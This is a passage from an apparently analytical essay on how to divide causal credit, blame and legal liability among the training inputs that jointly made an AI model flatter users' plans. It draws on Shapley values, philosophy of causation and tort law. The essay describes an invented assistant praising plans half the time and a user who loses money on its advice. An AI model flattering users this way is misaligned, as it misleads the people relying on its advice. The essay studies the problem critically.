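P's 15 points have the same weakness. Adding P raises the rate by 2, 4, 6 or 38 points, depending on which other inputs are present, and never by 15. A manager who read the 15 as a forecast would expect deleting the principle to lower the rate to 35 percent, but it would fall to 12. Such misreadings are likely. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of popular Shapley software and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

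They also question whether people want an additive division. They describe a beetle species that grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, giving it two thirds and each mutation one sixth. But "two thirds" doesn't show the most useful fact about the temperature, which is that changing it would have prevented the long wings.

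The Shapley value is best defended as a rule for fair division, not a description of a mechanism. Sivill and Flach describe the original problem as how players who cooperate should split their profits. On this view, equal shares make sense in the product example because none of the features could have produced anything without the others, so there is no reason to give one a larger share. A market that pays for data needs some division of this kind, even when no experiment could find a uniquely correct one.

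This reply seems right, but anyone who makes it concedes most of what Kumar and colleagues say. The reply gives an engineer no reason to use the shares to predict the effect of a repair. It also relies on an analogy, because a principle cannot earn money or refuse to cooperate. Fairness to P matters only insofar as it matters to people, such as those who wrote or chose P.

The average does not show how the inputs interact, so the company can publish the interaction terms along with the shares. The table below compares the invented case with another pipeline whose inputs have purely additive effects of 15, 13.5 and 19.5 points.

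| Inputs present | Invented case (percent) | Additive pipeline (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| P | 4 | 17 |
| S | 3 | 15.5 |
| R | 8 | 21.5 |
| P and S | 7 | 30.5 |
| P and R | 14 | 36.5 |
| S and R | 12 | 35 |
| P, S and R | 50 | 50 |

The two pipelines have identical Shapley values, but deleting P lowers the rate to 12 percent in the invented case and only to 35 percent in the additive one. The interaction terms distinguish the pipelines, because the additive one has none. Calculating the three shares from the seven terms loses information, so the terms can't be recovered from the shares.

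Publishing every term becomes impractical as the list of inputs grows, since ten inputs have 1,023 terms. A company could instead publish the largest terms and the removal effect of each input. A reader could then see whether an input with a share of 15 points adds 15 points in every pipeline or adds almost nothing unless the others are present.

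## Asking which people were responsible

The person who wrote P can deserve blame, unlike P itself, but P's 15 points don't measure how much. The same is true of the points for S and R and the people who chose them. Even if everyone accepted the Shapley value, a causal share leaves out most of what matters for blame. Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, notes that we cause many things that we could not have foreseen and are not morally responsible for.

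Blame also need not add up to a fixed total. If two colleagues agree to lie to a customer, the second person's involvement does not halve the first one's blame. Compensation does have a fixed total, because a customer who lost $100,000 should get $100,000 back. A rule for dividing payments can therefore be useful without measuring anyone's blame.

### What each person could know, control and prevent

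At least six groups of people contributed to the praise in the invented case.

| People | What they could know | What they controlled | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the pretraining text | Almost nothing about the assistant | Their own pages | Almost nothing, since one author's pages hardly affect the model |
| Writer of P | The principle, and perhaps the plans for the rest | The wording | Most of the praise, since the rate is 12 percent without P |
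| Writers of the seed prompts | What the prompts were about | The choice of subjects | Most of the praise, since the rate is 14 percent without S |
| Raters whose comparisons trained R | The answers in front of them and the rubric | Their own judgments | Very little individually |
| Engineers who chose the filter | Which examples it kept | The criterion for keeping them | Perhaps most of the praise, but the company never varied the filter |
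| Engineers who combined the parts | Every input and, after a test, the behavior rate | Whether to test, change or release the assistant | Most of the praise, by changing P, S or R, or all of the harm, by not releasing the assistant |

The writer of P could have prevented most of the praise by leaving out one sentence, but she may have had no reason to. Anthropic's constitutional method used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so a rater who made 1,000 of them would have supplied less than 1 percent. If every rater prefers warm answers, the reward model will score warm answers higher, and no single rater can prevent this, though whoever wrote the rubric could have.

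### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern include knowledge by defining a *degree of blame*. They list the situations that a person considered possible before acting, and assign each a probability. A situation covers both the facts and how the world works, so a doctor may be unsure whether a patient has high blood pressure and also unsure what a drug does. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over these situations:

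blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill the prisoner.

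Suppose that the writer of P knows the company will use S, and that the behavior counts as occurring at a rate of 20 percent or more. If she is certain that the reward model will score accuracy only, she expects a rate of 7 percent at most. P is not a cause of the behavior in any situation she considers possible, so her degree of blame is 0, although P's actual degree of responsibility is 1. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will use R, and knows what the combination would do, her blame is:

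0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The engineer who combined the inputs knew that all three were present. But if he had tested each one separately and assumed their effects were additive, he would have expected a rate of 11 percent, so his degree of blame would also be 0.

Most people would object that the engineer should have tested the combination. Chockler and Halpern allow for this. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous has a degree of blame of 0 relative to what he believed, but a high one relative to what he would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, the engineer's blame rises from 0 to 1 if we use the beliefs he would have had after testing the finished assistant once. The writer's blame also rises if she should have read a document containing the plans for R and should have foreseen the interaction.

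The formula cannot determine what someone should have known, because that depends on the standard of care for the job, which the engineer and his critics would be arguing about. The definition also leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A writer who added P to comfort discouraged users would get the same score as one who added it to keep them hooked, if both had the same beliefs about its effects.

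### Whether causes come in degrees

If some causes contributed more to an outcome than others, that difference might at least supply the causal part of blame. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein calls the underlying principle *Proportionality*: other things being equal, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. She finds the principle plausible but shows that it gives no clear answer in a simple pair of cases.

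In both cases, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim, who dies. In the first, one bullet would have been enough. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him. If causing means producing an effect, each assassin contributed more in the first case, because each shot was enough to kill. If causing means that the effect depends on the cause, each contributed more in the second, because either assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein does not choose between these readings. She concludes that the causal relation behind Proportionality is indeterminate, and argues that no leading theory of causation captures the differences that matter morally.

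The degree of responsibility is consistent with the second reading, since it gives each jointly necessary input a score of 1 and each interchangeable input a score of 1/2. The Shapley value gives equal shares in both cases. Neither result shows which reading someone should use when assigning blame.

Proportionality also exposes people to what Bernstein calls *proportionality luck*, in which circumstances beyond a person's control change the size of their contribution. With S in place, P raises the rate of praise by 4 points under the accuracy-only reward model and by 38 under R. If P's writer had no say over the reward model, a colleague's decision made her contribution more than nine times as large. Someone who finds it unfair to blame her more for this has a reason to reject Proportionality, or to base blame on what she could foresee.

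Other philosophers have tried to measure contributions directly. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, follow a 2009 article in which Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used power indices, which were developed to measure influence in voting. A standard index counts, for each member, the winning combinations that would lose if that member left. At a cut-off of 10 percent, three combinations in the invented case are enough to produce the behavior: P and R, S and R, and all three inputs. R is indispensable to all three combinations, while P and S are each indispensable to one, so R gets 3/5 of the total and the others 1/5 each. The Shapley value for the same yes-or-no outcome gives R 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

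Helen Beebee and Alex Kaiserman take an intermediate position, according to the *Introduction* to a symposium on war and causation. They hold that something either is a cause or is not, but that causes can contribute to different degrees. On their view, a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient by itself.

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that degrees of causal contribution are an illusion. Her summary of the argument, *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, uses the example of a bean dish. Its main ingredient is black beans, though any other beans would have done, and it contains a little cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

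In the invented case, R ranks first on both criteria, but by different margins. Adding R alone raises the rate by three times as much as adding P alone, while removing R lowers it by only 13 percent more than removing P. If blame were proportional to contribution, the person who chose R would deserve three times as much blame as P's writer under the first criterion, but only slightly more under the second.

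*It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023) replies to Sartorio with an example more favorable to degrees of causation, a man who gets drunk on both moonshine and light beer. Calling the moonshine more of a cause sounds sensible. But both drinks contain alcohol, so we can compare the amounts using what Sober would call a common currency. P, S and R have no common currency, so the example does little to support degrees of causation in their case.

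In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that causation between particular events comes in degrees, but find it plausible that causation between types of event does. On that view, it could make sense to say that warm reward models cause more flattery than encouraging principles do, but not that R caused more of one particular flattering reply than P did. Blame usually concerns particular events, so this compromise would not help much in assigning it.

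### Harm that cannot be divided

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers settle this question. Suppose a user mortgages his house because the assistant called his plan inspired, and he loses $100,000. The company bought S and R from two suppliers, and nobody can identify which part of the loss came from the reward model.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, explain that under *several liability* each wrongdoer owes the victim only a share of the damages. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can claim contributions from the others. The difference matters most when a wrongdoer cannot pay. If a court assigned a bankrupt supplier 30 percent of the responsibility, the user would lose $30,000 under several liability, but the company would have to cover that amount under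 joint and several liability.

English courts have treated diseases differently depending on whether the harm can be divided. More dust makes silicosis worse, so in several cases the courts have made each employer pay for only its own share. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, is indivisible. More asbestos raises the risk of getting it, but scientists cannot determine which fibers caused a particular patient's cancer.

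Enid Costello, who worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her employer had wrongly exposed her to a small amount of asbestos, which added 18 percent to what she would have breathed in from the general atmosphere. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the employer argued before the UK Supreme Court that it should be liable only if it had at least doubled her risk. The judges unanimously disagreed and held it liable for all of the damage.

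Luo and colleagues read the figure as a relative risk of 1.18, which is correct if risk rises in proportion to exposure. The workplace then accounted for 0.18/1.18 of her risk, or about 15 percent. They write that the court assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure. This is true of the payment, but the court did not find that the other asbestos had contributed nothing.

The law had changed three times in the years before the case. In 2002, the House of Lords created a special rule for mesothelioma, under which a victim needed to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk. In 2006, it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, which would have meant roughly 15 percent for Costello's employer. Parliament overturned that decision the same year and made each responsible party liable for the full damages. The employer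 owed 100 percent rather than 15 percent because of Parliament's choice about who should pay when the cause is unknown, not because of medical knowledge.

The special rule may be a poor precedent for training. It exists because nobody can establish what caused a given mesothelioma, and the UK Supreme Court said that courts may return to the ordinary test if medical science makes this appropriate. A company can often retrain a model without the suspect input. Where that is affordable, a court has less reason to excuse a claimant from showing that the input made a difference. It may still be impossible, though, to show that a particular user would have received different advice.

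### Dividing damages with the Shapley value

Even when every wrongdoer owes the victim the full amount, they need a way to divide it among themselves. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value. They first require that nobody pay less than the damage he would have caused alone, or more than the damage his involvement added. The same limits apply to groups.

Suppose a careless driver injures someone, causing $60,000 in damage, and a careless surgeon then adds $40,000. The surgeon could not have harmed this patient without the accident, so he should pay between nothing and $40,000, and the driver should pay the rest. The Shapley value splits the additional $40,000 equally, so the driver pays $80,000 and the surgeon pays $20,000. A judge who considers the surgeon more at fault can give him a larger weight. If that weight is three quarters, the surgeon pays $30,000 and the driver pays $70,000.

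Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the two steps in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a guide to American law by the American Law Institute. The court divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the example, the court assigns the first $60,000 to the driver alone because of causation, then splits the other $40,000 according to fault.

Causation narrows the possible divisions much less when every act was necessary. If the absence of any one wrongdoer would have prevented all the damage, the limits allow each of them to pay anything from nothing to the full amount. The limits are nearly as wide in the invented case. If we treat each point of the 48-point rise as a unit of damage, the supplier of P could owe anything from 2 units to 38, the supplier of S from 1 to 36 and the supplier of R from 6 to 43. Ferey and Dehez prove that, in the games they study, each division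 within the limits results from some set of weights. A judge can therefore use the method to make a view of fault explicit and consistent, but not to show that the view is right.

Researchers also disagree about whether such rules encourage people to take care. Van Velthoven and van Wijck, in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, report that rules dividing a loss among the parties tend to be inefficient when causes act jointly, because the risk factors are not additive. Suppose two suppliers would each owe $50,000 of a $100,000 loss, and either could prevent it by spending $60,000. Neither will spend $60,000 to save $50,000, even though preventing the loss would cost less than the loss itself.

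*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds instead that the Shapley value ensures optimal incentives, essentially because the victim gets full compensation. Full compensation is not enough in the example, since the suppliers would together pay the whole $100,000 and still take no precautions. That could change if the court made one supplier responsible for the precaution and charged that supplier the full loss for neglecting it. A division can therefore be fair without preventing harm, and a court that wants both may have to consider more than how much each supplier pays.

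### When a model wrote the examples

So far, each input has had a human author, but suppose a model wrote the seed prompts in S. An engineer chose the model, told it to write requests from people excited about something, and kept every prompt that a classifier rated as realistic. Most of the prompts were about users' own plans. The human inputs were the choice of model, the instruction and the acceptance rule. Similarly, when a model grades answers, people may choose the grader and write its principles without judging a single answer.

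"Which human input caused this?" does badly on all three tests of a well-posed question. It may have no answer, because nobody decided to fill the prompts with users' plans. If it means any necessary human decision, it may have too many answers. A different model, instruction or acceptance rule might have produced different prompts, and the people who trained the prompt-writing model made decisions too.

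The answer may also change from one run to the next. Suppose the engineer runs the same instruction again and happens to get prompts on general subjects. The final assistant then praises plans 14 percent of the time instead of 50, although every human decision was the same. The difference comes from chance in the sampling, and the engineer's instruction explains only why both results were possible.

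A better question is which human decision, changed in a stated way, would have prevented the behavior. For example, would the rate have stayed below 20 percent if the acceptance rule had rejected prompts about users' own plans? To find out, the company can apply that rule, replace the rejected prompts with general ones and retrain. If the rate is then 14 percent, the answer is yes. Each proposed change has one answer. This one is fairly stable if the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, because 14 percent is then two standard deviations below the limit. A few more runs, each with newly generated prompts, would test it further.

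Several changes may succeed, in which case the answer is the full list of them. The question also covers decisions outside training. For example, a rule against releasing any assistant that praises plans 10 percent of the time or more would have protected users without changing any input.

Even if a change would have prevented the behavior, the person who could have made it may not be to blame. Deleting P would have worked, but its writer may have had no reason to delete it. An investigator who knows what went wrong can also think of changes that nobody would have considered at the time. For each change that would have worked, the investigator has to ask who had the authority to make it and what that person knew or should have known.

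### Should whoever combined the inputs answer for the result?

The company that assembled the pipeline is the obvious party to hold responsible. The suppliers of P, S and R would have seen rates of 4, 3 and 8 percent with only their own input present. The company could have discovered the 50 percent rate by testing the finished assistant once, without training the other seven models. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o, when it combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It would cost far more for every supplier to anticipate every possible pipeline than for each company to test its own. A company that has to pay for the harm also has a reason to run the test.

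Holding one party responsible also avoids what political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can plausibly deny responsibility, and the victim may find nobody to hold accountable. P's writer can blame the reward model, the reward model's supplier can blame the principle, and both can cite the low rates from their own tests.

But holding only one party answerable can hide faults further upstream. Suppose R's supplier had found that its reward model favored flattery and kept quiet about it. If the company always pays the full cost, the supplier has little reason to disclose the next such result. The company could test for flattery itself, but without the supplier's warning it might not think to. The same problem can occur inside the company if holding the company responsible means that no manager or engineer has to explain a decision.

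"Whoever combined the inputs" may also be more than one party. A developer might download a finished model and fine-tune it on a small set of prompts, completing a combination that someone else had nearly assembled. Holding the last party responsible for everything resembles the Shapley calculation with a single fixed order, in which R gets 43 of the 48 points because it comes last. This is reasonable if the last party could have tested the result and declined to release it, but much less so if an earlier developer concealed what the model was prone to do.

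Joint and several liability can keep the advantages of having one answerable party without excusing the others. The user who lost $100,000 would claim it from the company, which was in the best position to test the assistant, and would not have to investigate how it was trained. The company could then claim a contribution from R's supplier, with the amount depending on what the supplier knew and failed to disclose. To do so, it would need records of who supplied each input, what tests they had run and what they had told the company. Without those records, the company would have to pay the full amount itself, and the supplier could sell the same reward model to someone else.
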